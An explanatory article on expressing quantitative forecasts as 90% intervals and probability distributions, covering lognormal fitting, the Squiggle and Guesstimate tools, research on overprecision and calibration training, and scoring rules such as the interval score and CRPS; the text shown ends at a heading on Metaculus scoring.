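# Stating forecasts as distributions and 90% intervals rather than point estimates

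## What a 90% interval says and how it becomes a distribution

A quantitative forecast answers a question about how much, how many or when. The simplest kind is a point estimate, which is a single number. A forecaster can instead give an interval, which is a range that should contain the answer with a stated probability, or a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values the answer could take. Central banks, epidemiologists and forecasting websites use all three.

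Suppose a hospital has medicine for 300 patients, and two forecasters estimate how many patients an outbreak will send there. Both give 100 as their middle value, but the first is 90% sure the number will be between 90 and 110, while the second is 90% sure it will be between 10 and 1,000. The chance of running out of medicine is almost zero under the first forecast. It is about 22% under the second, if the forecaster's uncertainty follows a common shape called the lognormal. A manager who hears only "100" can't tell these situations apart, and so can't decide how much medicine to stock. To limit the risk of a shortage to 5%, the hospital needs medicine for 110 patients under the first forecast and for 1,000 under the second.

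A *quantile* is the value that the forecaster thinks the answer has a given chance of falling below. The *median* is the 50% quantile, as likely to be too high as too low. A *90% interval* runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, which leaves a 5% chance on each side. One such interval in ten should miss, so a single miss is weak evidence about a forecaster. The *hit rate*, measured over many questions, is the share of intervals that contained the true answer. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and hit rate, so a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer about 90% of the time. People's 90% intervals usually contain it much less often, which is called *overprecision*.

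A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. Someone who answers nine questions with "zero to a trillion" and the tenth with a range that is sure to miss will be right 90% of the time without giving any useful information. Forecasts are therefore also judged on *sharpness*, which is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of their hit rate. A good forecaster gives the narrowest intervals that are still calibrated, and scoring rules reward both calibration and sharpness.

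### The forecaster's interval and the statistician's

Forecasters often call their range a "90% confidence interval", which can cause confusion because the term has an older meaning in classical statistics. There, a confidence interval is calculated from a sample, such as data from a poll or a drug trial. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) gives the standard interpretation that if researchers repeated the same experiment endlessly and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The percentage describes the procedure, not the chance that the true value lies inside any particular interval.

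*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* quotes Jerzy Neyman, who founded the theory of confidence intervals, describing their use as "devoid of any 'belief'" about the value. The paper also points out that a sound classical procedure can sometimes produce an interval that is infinitesimally narrow, or even empty, while keeping its stated long-run average coverage.

A forecaster's interval states a belief, so it needs no sample and can concern something that will happen only once. The closest statistical equivalent is the Bayesian credible interval, which gives a probability for the value itself but requires extra assumptions about what was plausible beforehand. People often misread a confidence interval as giving that probability too. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found this misreading in every population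 that researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and substantial education. A poll's margin of error, for example, covers random sampling error but not the chance that the pollster reached the wrong people, so a forecaster who adopts it as a personal 90% interval will probably end up with one that is too narrow.

### From two endpoints to a curve

A 90% interval does not specify the shape of the distribution, so someone has to choose one to get from "10 to 1,000" to "a 22% chance of more than 300". For quantities that cannot go below zero and might be several times larger or smaller than expected, the usual choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Equal multiples above and below the median are then equally extreme. For example, if the median is 100, then 1,000 is as extreme as 10.

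A bell curve has two settings, its centre and its spread, so two endpoints are enough to fix it. Call the endpoints a and b, and write ln for the natural logarithm. The centre lies halfway between the logged endpoints:

mu = (ln a + ln b) / 2

The spread, or standard deviation, follows from a known property of the bell curve: 5% of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the centre and 5% more than 1.645 below. The distance between the logged endpoints is therefore 3.29 standard deviations:

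sigma = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29

For an interval of 10 to 1,000, this gives a mu of 4.605 and a sigma of 1.40. Exponentiating mu gives the median, which is always the square root of a times b, here 100. The chance of exceeding 300 is about 22%, because ln 300 lies 0.78 standard deviations above mu and about 22% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The square root of the product of the endpoints also gives a quick check on whether a lognormal fits the forecaster's beliefs. Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for people who build health simulations, suggests a lognormal for positive, unbounded quantities when the best single value is close to that square root. (The guide uses 95% intervals, for which the divisor is 3.92.) For an interval of 10 to 1,000, the square root is 100, so a lognormal doesn't fit the beliefs of a forecaster who thinks the most likely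 value is around 500.

The *mean* of this distribution, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is about 266, compared with a median of 100. A lognormal's mean equals its median multiplied by e raised to the power of sigma squared over 2, and for a range this wide the multiplier is 2.66. The long right tail raises the mean. Outcomes above 1,000 have only a 5% chance but contribute about 40% of it. For the forecast of 90 to 110, the mean and median differ by a fraction of a percent, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

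A point estimate from a wide forecast is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether it is the median or the mean. Someone betting on whether there will be more or fewer patients wants the median. A health ministry that will pay for many such outbreaks wants the mean, because the expected total is the mean multiplied by the number of outbreaks. If the ministry budgets for the median of 100 patients each time, it will run out of money, even though half of the outbreaks come in below budget.

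### Guesstimate and Squiggle

Few people will do this arithmetic by hand for every input, but free software from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) can do it for them. According to its *About* page, QURI is a nonprofit that aims to advance forecasting and "epistemics", roughly the craft of reaching accurate beliefs. Ozzie Gooen founded Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain numbers, in 2016 and started QURI in 2019. QURI now runs Guesstimate and also developed Squiggle, a small programming language for the same purpose. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), QURI has stopped developing new software and has no full-time employees left, but it has funding to keep both tools running for at least four years.

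In both Guesstimate and Squiggle, the user types a range such as `10 to 1000`. Guesstimate's *Input Types* lists three shapes that the range can take. The normal (bell curve) and the lognormal both treat the two numbers as a 90% interval, while the uniform treats them as the minimum and maximum, with every value in between equally likely. Squiggle's current documentation, *Dist*, defines "to" as shorthand for a lognormal with its 5% quantile at the first number and its 95% quantile at the second. Both numbers must be positive. An older Squiggle reference page says the lognormal was chosen because lognormals are common in practice. Squiggle users can also set a normal or lognormal from its 10% and 90% quantiles or from its 25% and 75% quantiles. QURI's *Squiggle 0.7.0* release note announced this option after several users had asked for it.

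The choice of shape matters a good deal, as the same two endpoints show:

| Shape for "10 to 1,000" | Median | Mean | Chance above 300 | Chance below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 100 | 266 | 22% | none |
| Normal | 505 | 505 | 75% | 5% |
| Uniform | 505 | 505 | 71% | none |

The tools are most useful for combining several uncertain numbers, which they do by sampling. By default, Squiggle stores each distribution as a long list of random draws. To multiply two distributions, it takes one draw from each list, multiplies the pair, records the result and repeats with the next pair. The thousands of products form the new distribution, and sorting them gives its quantiles. The same procedure works for sums, ratios and longer formulas, many of which have no simple exact solution.

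A typical published QURI model, in Sempere's (2022) *Simple estimation examples in Squiggle*, estimates the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in London by multiplying three factors: the chance of a direct confrontation between NATO and Russia (0.5% to 5%), the chance that it would lead to nuclear use in Europe (1% to 20%), and the chance that such use would include London (5% to 30%). For the first factor, one incident in 31 years, Turkey's shooting down of a Russian plane in 2015, suggested a rate of 3% to 6%, depending on whether the incident counted. Sempere chose a mostly lower range because he had a more serious confrontation in mind. The mean of the product is about 0.02% a year.

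Sempere then multiplied the monthly risk by 40 to 60 years of remaining life, which gives an expected loss of about seven hours of life for each month spent in London. This calculation requires the mean risk, because the median of his product is only about 0.009% a year. Multiplying three middle guesses would have given that lower figure, and less than half the expected loss.

### Why the endpoints do not multiply

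Suppose the hospital also needs to know how many nights of care the outbreak will require. The forecaster expects 10 to 1,000 patients and an average stay of 2 to 8 nights. Multiplying the two lower bounds together and the two upper bounds together gives 20 to 8,000 nights. Squiggle calculates `(2 to 8) * (10 to 1000)` as about 36 to 4,430 nights.

The software is right if the two factors are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the forecast of the other. Each factor has a 5% chance of falling below its lower endpoint, so the chance that both do is 5% of 5%, or one in 400. The total can also drop below 20 in other ways, such as with very few patients and ordinary stays, but its overall chance of doing so is only 2%. The range of 20 to 8,000 is really a 96% interval, because an unusually high draw on one factor is often paired with an ordinary or low draw on the other, and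 they partly cancel.

If both factors are lognormal, their product can be calculated exactly. The medians multiply, so the product's median is 4 times 100, or 400. The combined sigma is the square root of the sum of the squares of 0.42 and 1.40, which is 1.46, whereas simple addition would give 1.82. Going 1.645 combined sigmas either way from 400 on the log scale gives a 90% interval of 36 to 4,430. Because the number of patients has a much larger sigma than stay length, stay length adds very little to the uncertainty, and a forecaster with an hour to spare should use it to refine the patient estimate.

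### Where the method breaks

Independence is often the weakest assumption in such a model. A severe strain of a disease would send more patients to hospital and also keep them there longer. If the two factors always rose and fell together, the naive range of 20 to 8,000 would be the correct 90% interval, whereas if one always fell as the other rose, the interval would narrow to 80 to 2,000. Sempere's London model has the same problem, because a forecaster who misjudges how restrained governments are in a crisis will probably misjudge all three factors in the same direction. If those factors were completely dependent in this way, the mean risk would rise from about 0.02% to about 0.09% a year. Nobody thinks the dependence is total, but even partial dependence would raise the mean, and the three ranges entered into the model don't account for it.

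The default shape can also be clearly wrong. If a forecaster puts a proportion at 30% to 90%, Squiggle's lognormal gives a 2.5% chance that it exceeds 100%. The problem is more serious when there are two separate scenarios. Suppose the outbreak is equally likely to stay contained, with 10 to 30 patients, or to spread, with 400 to 1,000. The overall 90% interval is about 11 to 900, which is close to the forecast of 10 to 1,000. A lognormal through those endpoints puts about half of its probability between 50 and 300 patients, a range that is very unlikely in both scenarios. It also gives a 21% chance that the medicine runs out, when the forecaster believes the chance is 50%. Squiggle's `mixture` function can handle this case by blending several distributions with stated weights, but the forecaster has to notice that there are two scenarios, and Squiggle doesn't warn someone who types two endpoints.

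A 90% interval puts 5% of the probability above the upper endpoint but does not specify how far those outcomes extend. They might cluster just past 1,000 or run into the hundreds of thousands. The lognormal assigns their probabilities by formula. This hardly affects the median, but it affects the mean a lot, because 40% of the mean of 266 comes from outcomes above 1,000. Any decision that depends on rare disasters also depends on this part of the curve, which the forecaster did not estimate.

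### The charge of false precision

A common objection is that a smooth curve computed from two gut feelings looks like a measurement but isn't one. In presenting QURI's own Squiggle AI, a tool in which a language model writes the Squiggle code, Ozzie Gooen mentions an output that valued the social benefit of smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year. He calls it "clearly overconfident" and adds that QURI had no quantitative measure of the tool's quality.

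Human modellers can also be falsely precise. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in GiveWell's GiveDirectly Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, Nolan (2022) used Squiggle to rebuild a calculation by the charity evaluator GiveWell about GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. The mean cost of doubling one person's consumption for a year was $468.93, with a 95% interval from $130.56 to $1,185.44. Nolan says most of the input ranges were best guesses and writes, "I am uncertain about these uncertainties!" Quoting the ends of such a range to the cent is false precision, and "roughly $130 to $1,200" is better to remember.

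The usual reply is that a single number from the same gut feeling implies even more precision, because it has no width. GiveWell's original spreadsheet contained the same guesses without showing how uncertain they were. Leaving out the ranges can also hide the main finding. Sempere's post includes a partial replication of *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper about why humans see no sign of other civilisations. The midpoints of his ranges, taken on a log scale, multiply to about 3,000 civilisations in the Milky Way, which makes the lack of any sign of them seem baffling. But the full distribution leaves roughly a 10% chance that the expected number is below one. Most of the distribution's width comes from a single factor, the lifetime of a detectable civilisation, for which he allowed anything from 100 years to 10 billion.

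I think the reply justifies giving an interval instead of a point estimate, but it does not justify the smooth curve. Two honest endpoints give information about what a forecaster believes, and anyone can later check them against the outcome. The software mostly determines the curve's shape between and beyond those endpoints, so results that depend on the details of that shape deserve little trust.

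*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for the practice but concedes that it takes a lot of effort and needs a justification. A commenter on Nolan's post made the same point, that ranges have to be enough of an improvement to justify the extra time. Nolan's model took about 40 hours, while Sempere took ten minutes to compare a list of career options for an acquaintance, using ranges for value, chance of success and effort.

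## Why stated intervals are too narrow and what training changes

A model built from 90% intervals is only as accurate as their endpoints, which people without training usually put too close together. The decision analysts Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa documented this in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which circulated as a draft from 1969 and was published in 1982. Most of their participants were Harvard Business School students who already knew the basics of decision analysis. For each unknown quantity, such as the share of respondents who preferred bourbon to Scotch, the students gave their 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles and two extreme values.

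When Alpert and Raiffa asked students for 25% and 75% quantiles, half of the true answers should have fallen between them. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes their finding that twice as many fell outside that range as inside it. The students did worse with more extreme quantiles. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, reports that one subgroup gave 1% and 99% quantiles, and 46% of the true answers fell outside them instead of 2%. A second subgroup gave 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles, and 40% fell outside. A third gave the "minimum" and "maximum" possible values, and 47% fell outside. A fourth gave "astonishingly" low and high values, and 38% fell outside. The students apparently gave much the same range whatever level of confidence Alpert and Raiffa asked for.

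Alpert and Raiffa then asked three new groups ten questions, gave them a detailed report on their results, and urged them to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" (a fractile is a quantile). The groups then answered ten new questions.

| | Answers inside middle-50% range | Answers outside 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect calibration | 50% | 2% |
| Two groups, before feedback | 33% | 39% |
| Same groups, after feedback | 44% | 23% |
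| Third group, before feedback | 36% | 21% |
| Same group, after feedback | 43% | 9% |

Feedback helped all three groups, but even the best result left more than four times as many misses as there should have been.

Alpert and Raiffa warned that telling people to widen their ranges is not good enough, because people and questions vary so much. In their data, 58% of the answers to two questions about the students' own preferences fell inside the middle-50% ranges. Those ranges were already slightly too wide, so a rule that widened every range would have made them worse.

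Fitting a curve doesn't solve the problem either. For a few participants, Alpert and Raiffa fitted a smooth distribution to the three middle quantiles and used its tails in place of the stated extremes. The true values fell outside the fitted extremes just as often, because the middle quantiles were also too close together. A Squiggle user who enters 25% and 75% quantiles instead of a 90% interval could likewise get a distribution that is too narrow.

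### Professionals in their own field

Students answering trivia have little at stake, so the results might not apply to experts. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports on ten years of quarterly surveys of senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers. They forecast the return of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the next year. They also gave a low value, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would fall below it, and a high value, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would exceed it. Across 13,346 forecasts, these 80% intervals contained the actual return 36.3% of the time.

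The 13,346 forecasts cover only 40 overlapping outcomes, including the 2008 crash, because all the executives in a given quarter were forecasting the same number. Bad luck could explain part of the low hit rate, but not all of it, since the hit rate was only 59% even in the calmest quarters. The average interval was also just 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

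The executives learned from their mistakes, but slowly. Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues found in *The Persistence of Miscalibration* that executives widened their intervals considerably after a miss but remained miscalibrated. Benefits Canada, a trade publication, reports that the intervals widened by about 7.5 percentage points on average and needed to widen by another 23.1 for proper calibration. Even the executives with the longest track records were still miscalibrated.

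Weather forecasters are the usual counterexample. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forecasters gave 75% intervals for the next day's high temperature, and 27% and 21% of the temperatures fell outside, close to the ideal 25%. These forecasters had worked with probabilities every day for years and found out the next day whether they were right. But daily practice doesn't guarantee that intervals will be wide enough. In another experiment, on temperature and rainfall up to five days ahead, about 30% of outcomes fell outside the forecasters' 98% ranges.

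### Three explanations

The best-known explanation is anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed. A forecaster estimating how many patients an outbreak will send to hospital first thinks of a likely number, perhaps 100, then moves down and up from it to find the endpoints, and stops too soon.

This account predicts underconfidence when someone else names a value and asks how likely the answer is to exceed it. The forecaster then has no best guess to start from and may start from 50% instead, so adjusting too little would leave the probabilities too close to 50%. Tversky and Kahneman reported data that fit this prediction, but the psychologist Gordon Pitz found overconfidence when he supplied the values. An experiment by Selvidge also fits the theory poorly. People who gave their middle quantiles before the extremes missed 8% of the time with their 98% ranges,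 while people who began with the extremes missed 16% of the time. If a central anchor were the whole problem, beginning in the middle should have led to more misses.

Another explanation is that people think of too few possibilities. Suppose a forecaster recalls a few similar outbreaks and uses the smallest and largest as the ends of a 90% interval. If the new outbreak is a random draw from the same population, a range based on n past cases will contain it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1). With four cases that probability is 60%, so the interval is much too narrow even if the forecaster makes no other mistake. Reaching 90% takes 19 cases.

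Pitz similarly proposed that people judge their uncertainty by how many different routes to an answer they can think of, so they should be less overprecise about subjects they know well. He tested this by asking for ranges that should contain the answer a third of the time. The ranges contained it 23% of the time for the populations of countries, 27% for the heights of well-known buildings and 47% for the ages of famous people, the subject he thought people knew most about.

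A study by Thomas Brown shows that a shortage of remembered cases doesn't fully explain why intervals are too narrow. He gave 31 people extensive historical data with each question, such as eight years of quarterly figures for a question about consumer prices. Their 98% ranges still missed the true value 42% of the time. On 11 of the 14 questions, they would have had no misses if they had copied the historical minimum and maximum.

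A third explanation is that people give narrow ranges on purpose because narrow ranges are more useful. Goldenson and Stoddard (2013), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, also argue that a narrow range close to the right answer is better than a wider one, even if the narrow range misses the answer.

People mostly seem to believe in the narrow ranges they give, though, rather than knowingly trading accuracy for usefulness. Pitz had six people state ranges that should each contain the answer a third of the time, and a few days later offered them bets based on those ranges. They strongly preferred to bet that the answer lay inside, which they shouldn't have done if they knew the ranges were too narrow. Incentives don't seem to matter much either, since Pickhardt and Wallace found that course credit made no difference to the number of misses. In a study by Hession and McCarthy, the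 instructions urged people to check that their middle ranges captured half of the probability, and most of those who made changes narrowed their ranges further.

### Asking for probabilities instead of endpoints

The way a question is asked makes a large difference to how often the true value falls outside the stated range. Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards asked one group for quantiles in the usual way, and 34% of the true values fell outside the resulting 98% ranges. They gave another group specific values and asked for probabilities, such as how likely it was that Canada's population exceeded 25 million. Only 5% of the true values fell outside the 98% ranges derived from these probabilities. The groups had only seven to nine people each.

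Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found the same contrast between producing a range and evaluating one. The reason may be that people rely on too few remembered cases. If someone recalls four cases, the smallest and largest are nearly always less extreme than those in the whole population, so an interval based on them will be too narrow. But the share of those four cases that exceeds 300 is an unbiased, though rough, estimate of the chance of exceeding 300.

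It is therefore probably better to derive a 90% interval from probabilities than to ask for the interval directly. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) divided the range of possible answers into bins and asked people for the probability of each, which reduced overprecision. For the hospital, the bins might be under 30 patients, 30 to 100, 100 to 300, 300 to 1,000 and above 1,000. Adding up the probabilities then gives the 5% and 95% quantiles. But across the two weather experiments with 75% intervals, the five forecasters who chose their own endpoints were better calibrated than the four who assigned probabilities to fixed ranges, though these groups are very small.

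The alternative is to accept the narrow range and correct it afterwards. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* suggests writing down a natural range without thinking hard about its confidence level, then stretching it by a fixed factor. On a bell curve, raising the hit rate from 33% to 50% requires a range about 1.5 times as wide. By the same reasoning, if a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the answer only half the time, they need to be about 2.4 times as wide, on a log scale for positive quantities. A range of 50 to 200 patients would become roughly 18 to 540.

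But the factor depends on the person and the subject, as Alpert and Raiffa warned. It also stops working if forecasters know about it and adjust their ranges in advance. The psychologist Jon Baron replied to the proposal that he doubted any mathematical fix would work consistently, but thought psychological techniques might help a lot.

### Hubbard's training

The best-known set of such techniques comes from Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who wrote *How to Measure Anything*. His company, Hubbard Decision Research, sells an online course that takes three to four hours. Kelly and Mandel describe each module in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*.

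Trainees start each question with an absurdly wide range, perhaps 1 to 100,000 patients for the outbreak, and then narrow it. If people stop adjusting too soon, starting with such a wide range should leave them with one that is too wide rather than too narrow.

They then apply the equivalent bet to each endpoint separately. A trainee whose upper endpoint is 1,000 patients imagines two ways to win $1,000. One pays if the number of patients is below 1,000, and the other pays if the trainee wins on a wheel with a 95% chance of winning. A trainee who would rather spin the wheel is less than 95% sure and should raise the endpoint. A trainee who would rather bet on the number of patients can lower it. The endpoint is right when the trainee has no preference. The lower endpoint works the same way, and a 5% chance of missing on each side makes a 90% interval.

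The bet replaces producing a quantile with the easier task of judging the probability of a given value. It still relies on people noticing their own doubt, and Pitz's participants preferred to bet on ranges that were too narrow. The course tells trainees that most people prefer the wheel at first but then don't widen their ranges enough, so it has them start with wide ranges.

The next step is a "premortem", a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. Trainees assume that their answer is wrong, explain how that could have happened and adjust the range. They take six tests in all, with feedback on each. The first is a benchmark before they learn any technique, and the second comes before the premortem. They can practise the whole procedure on the last four, which each have 20 interval questions and 20 true/false questions.

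The course teaches that calibrated people typically get 17 to 19 of the 20 intervals right and that a score below 14 suggests overconfidence. A perfectly calibrated person would score below 14 only about once in 400 tests, so a score that low is strong evidence of poor calibration. A score of 14 or more is much weaker evidence of good calibration, because someone whose 90% intervals contain the true value only 70% of the time would still reach it on about 60% of tests.

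The course also shows trainees how much earlier groups improved, but those results come from the company that sells it. Someone who attended a shorter Hubbard webinar reports in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that two other participants went from gross overconfidence to perfect calibration on the final set of questions. A single set has too few questions to establish perfect calibration.

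### An independent test

Kelly and Mandel tested the full course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts and published the results in 2024. The analysts answered 20 interval questions and 20 true/false questions about a week before the course, and a matched set usually within a few days after it. All the test questions were about the populations of large cities, while the course used general knowledge questions, so any improvement had to carry over to a new subject.

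On the interval questions, the gap between 90% and the analysts' actual hit rate shrank (d = 1.05), with an average improvement slightly larger than the standard deviation of the analysts' individual improvements. The published averages and test statistics imply that the hit rate rose from roughly 40% to roughly 75%, still short of 90%. Every analyst took the course, so there was no untrained group to show how much of the gain came from taking a similar test twice. The second test also came too soon to show whether the gain lasts.

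On the true/false statements, by contrast, the analysts were more underconfident after the course than before it. For each statement, they gave an answer and their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. Before the course, they were right 80% of the time and were already underconfident. Afterwards, they were right 76% of the time, a drop that could be due to chance, but their confidence had fallen more than their accuracy.

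Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made the analysts less confident in general. Better self-knowledge should have lowered their confidence on the interval questions and raised it on the true/false ones. It should also have helped the same people on both, but the analysts who improved most on one type of question improved no more than their peers on the other. The course content also supports this conclusion, since it covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and a premortem involves looking only for reasons to doubt an answer.

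The strongest evidence for this argument is that results on the two tasks moved in opposite directions. The missing correlation is weaker evidence, because scores on 20 questions are noisy enough to hide a modest link. If Kelly and Mandel are right, the course should help with intervals, where nearly everyone starts out overconfident, but could harm people who are already calibrated or too cautious. Intelligence analysts may be too cautious in their daily work, since an earlier analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts, by Mandel and a colleague, found underconfidence.

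Older research also suggests that calibration training only partly carries over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, found modest carry-over to several related tasks and none to two others.

### Questions from the participants' own work

Goldenson and Stoddard ran their study at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 36 participants were mostly graduate students with industry experience, plus some institute staff and members of a cost-estimation class in Australia. Fourteen of them took four general-knowledge tests, which included some of Hubbard's questions, and the median hit rate of their 90% intervals rose from 40% to 80%. Twenty-nine took three tests about real software projects, with questions such as how many person-years of work a project had needed, and their median hit rate rose from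 10% to 70%.

The larger gain on the software questions is not all due to training, because from the second test on, Goldenson and Stoddard added more detail about each project and tables of data on similar projects. This study had no untrained group either.

Seven people who took the general-knowledge tests the day before the software tests gave wider ranges on the software questions than seven colleagues who had skipped the general tests. Their hit rates were also higher, although the difference was statistically significant on only one of the three tests. Their best guesses were no more accurate. This fits Kelly and Mandel's view that general training mostly lowers confidence. Even this effect could wear off, as one participant wrote, "Went back to my bad habits for the first test".

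The data on similar projects improved the participants' best guesses, which lower confidence can't do. Over the three software tests, the typical error of those guesses fell from 88% of the true value to 19%. The participants' ranges widened sharply to 70% of the true value on the second test, then narrowed to 48% on the third. Brown's participants also had good historical data but largely failed to use it. Besides the data, Goldenson and Stoddard's participants had received repeated feedback and advice to think about related facts before settling on a range, and most later said they had done so.

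## How interval and distribution forecasts are scored

The training studies measured progress mainly by hit rate. Hit rate is a poor score on its own because a forecaster can meet the 90% target exactly by giving nine ranges of "zero to a trillion" and one that is sure to miss.

Hit rates on short tests are also very noisy. A calibrated person who gives twenty 90% intervals gets exactly 18 right only 29% of the time, and gets 16 or fewer right 13% of the time. Someone whose intervals contain the answer only 80% of the time gets 17 or more right on 41% of such tests.

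Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022), in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, examined how many questions a sound calibration test needs. The usual test compares an expert's hit rate directly with the stated confidence. If only an exact match counts, calibrated experts pass longer tests less often, with a pass rate of 39% on ten questions and 13% on 100. They propose presuming instead that an expert is miscalibrated until the results point to a true hit rate between 85% and 95%. With 250 questions, an expert needs 223 to 231 hits to pass outright, and a perfectly calibrated expert does so only a little over 60% of the time. Expert panels usually answer between 10 and 30 questions.

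### The interval score

The interval score charges a forecaster for width as well as for misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to papers by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. For an interval from l to u:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the answer falls outside the interval)

Here α is the intended chance of a miss, which is 0.1 for a 90% interval, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 20 points to the score. Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign so that higher is better, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent work treats lower as better. Suppose a forecaster's 90% interval is 20 to 60 patients. If 50 arrive, the score is the width of the interval, 40. If 70 arrive, the outcome is 10 above the interval and the score is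 40 + 10 × 20 = 240.

The interval score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the upper end from 60 to 61. The extra width always adds 1 point to the penalty, but the change removes 20 points whenever the answer lies above the interval. Raising the end therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of exceeding it is more than one in 20. The best upper end leaves exactly 5% above it, which is the definition of the upper end of a 90% interval. By the same argument, the best lower end leaves 5% below it.

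The penalty for a miss has to grow with the distance between the outcome and the interval. With a flat penalty of 100 points per miss, a forecaster who believed "10 to 1,000" would score better by giving an interval of zero width and accepting the penalty.

The table compares three forecasters predicting the same quantity, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each presents their range as a 90% interval.

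| Interval | True hit rate | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.674 to 0.674 | 50% | 1.35 | 5.97 | 7.3 |
| −1.645 to 1.645 (honest) | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.1 |
| −3 to 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.0 |

An honest 90% interval has an expected score of 4.1. Halving its width and doubling it are about equally bad, with expected scores of 6.3 and 6.6. Small errors raise the score only slightly. A forecaster whose "90%" intervals are really 80% intervals expects a score of 4.5, and it takes many questions to distinguish that from 4.1 because one large miss can swamp the average.

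Reporting the hit rate and average width side by side can mislead, as a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows. They produced 100,000 forecasts for a series whose next value was sometimes easy to predict and sometimes hard. Three methods gave 95% intervals, and all three had hit rates within a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. One method had the smallest average width, 3.79, because it gave intervals of zero width when the uncertainty was greatest. Its interval score was 10.64, worse than the 9.55 of the method whose intervals reflected the actual uncertainty, which had an average width of 4.00. The third method gave the same interval every time, regardless of the current state of the series, and scored 16.09.

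### Questions of different sizes

When questions differ in scale, those with the largest numbers dominate an average of raw interval scores. A forecast of 2% to 4% inflation scores 22 if the answer is 5%. A forecast that a country has 80 to 84 million people scores 4 million even if the true figure is in that range. The inflation forecast missed badly, but it has no visible effect on the average of the two scores.

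The solution is to take the logarithm of both endpoints and the outcome before applying the formula. Width then depends on the ratio of the endpoints. An interval of 10 to 1,000 patients has a width of ln 100, or 4.6, and an outcome of 2,000 adds a penalty of 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. The score remains proper because logarithms preserve order, so an upper endpoint with 5% of the probability above it still has 5% above it. Changing the units, for example from people to millions of people, does not change the score.

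Logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, recommends them for positive quantities that could span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. He prefers the version without logarithms for questions whose answers are on similar scales, such as the years of twentieth-century events.

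### Scoring a whole distribution

The interval score uses only two quantiles. A forecaster who gives a full distribution can get a *logarithmic score*, the natural log of the forecast's probability density at the true answer x:

log score = ln p(x)

The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density, or the height of the curve, at the observed outcome, and higher scores are better. The log score is proper, but the density itself is not, because a forecaster can raise the expected density by concentrating probability on the most likely value.

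Gneiting and Raftery show how much damage this can do, using 16,015 records of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and actual errors were typically about 1.55 times as large as the spread among the runs, so the forecasts needed widening. They drew a bell curve around the average of each set of runs, multiplied its spread by various factors and looked for the factor with the best average score. The best factor was 2.41 under the log score but 0.05 under scoring by height. Multiplying by 0.05 would have turned forecasts that were already too narrow into near point estimates.

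The main alternative is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the forecast probability that the answer x will be y or less, and 1{y ≥ x} is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. At each threshold y, the formula takes the squared error of this yes/no forecast, known as its Brier score. The integral adds up these scores over all thresholds, and a lower total is better. The total is in the units of the quantity, such as patients. For a point estimate it equals the absolute error, so point estimates and distributions can be compared on the same scale.

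Unlike the log score, the CRPS gives credit for probability placed close to the outcome. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, illustrates this with two forecasts of the goals in a football match, and the same applies to the hospital example. Suppose 100 patients arrive. Two forecasters each gave exactly 100 a 50% chance, but the first put the other 50% on 110 and the second put it on 1,000. Their log scores are identical, but the first has a CRPS of 2.5 patients and the second has one of 225.

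Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast's score should depend on how close it came to the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view that only the probability given to a small region around the truth matters when judging a scientist's conclusions, and report that atmospheric scientists have argued otherwise. For the hospital, closeness matters because preparing for 110 patients costs much less than preparing for 1,000.

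The log score separates forecasts of rare events better than squared error does. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9, while their squared errors are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. The log score also penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the CRPS does, which is why the weather forecasts needed more widening to get their best log score (2.41) than their best CRPS (1.62).

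### How Metaculus scores numeric questions

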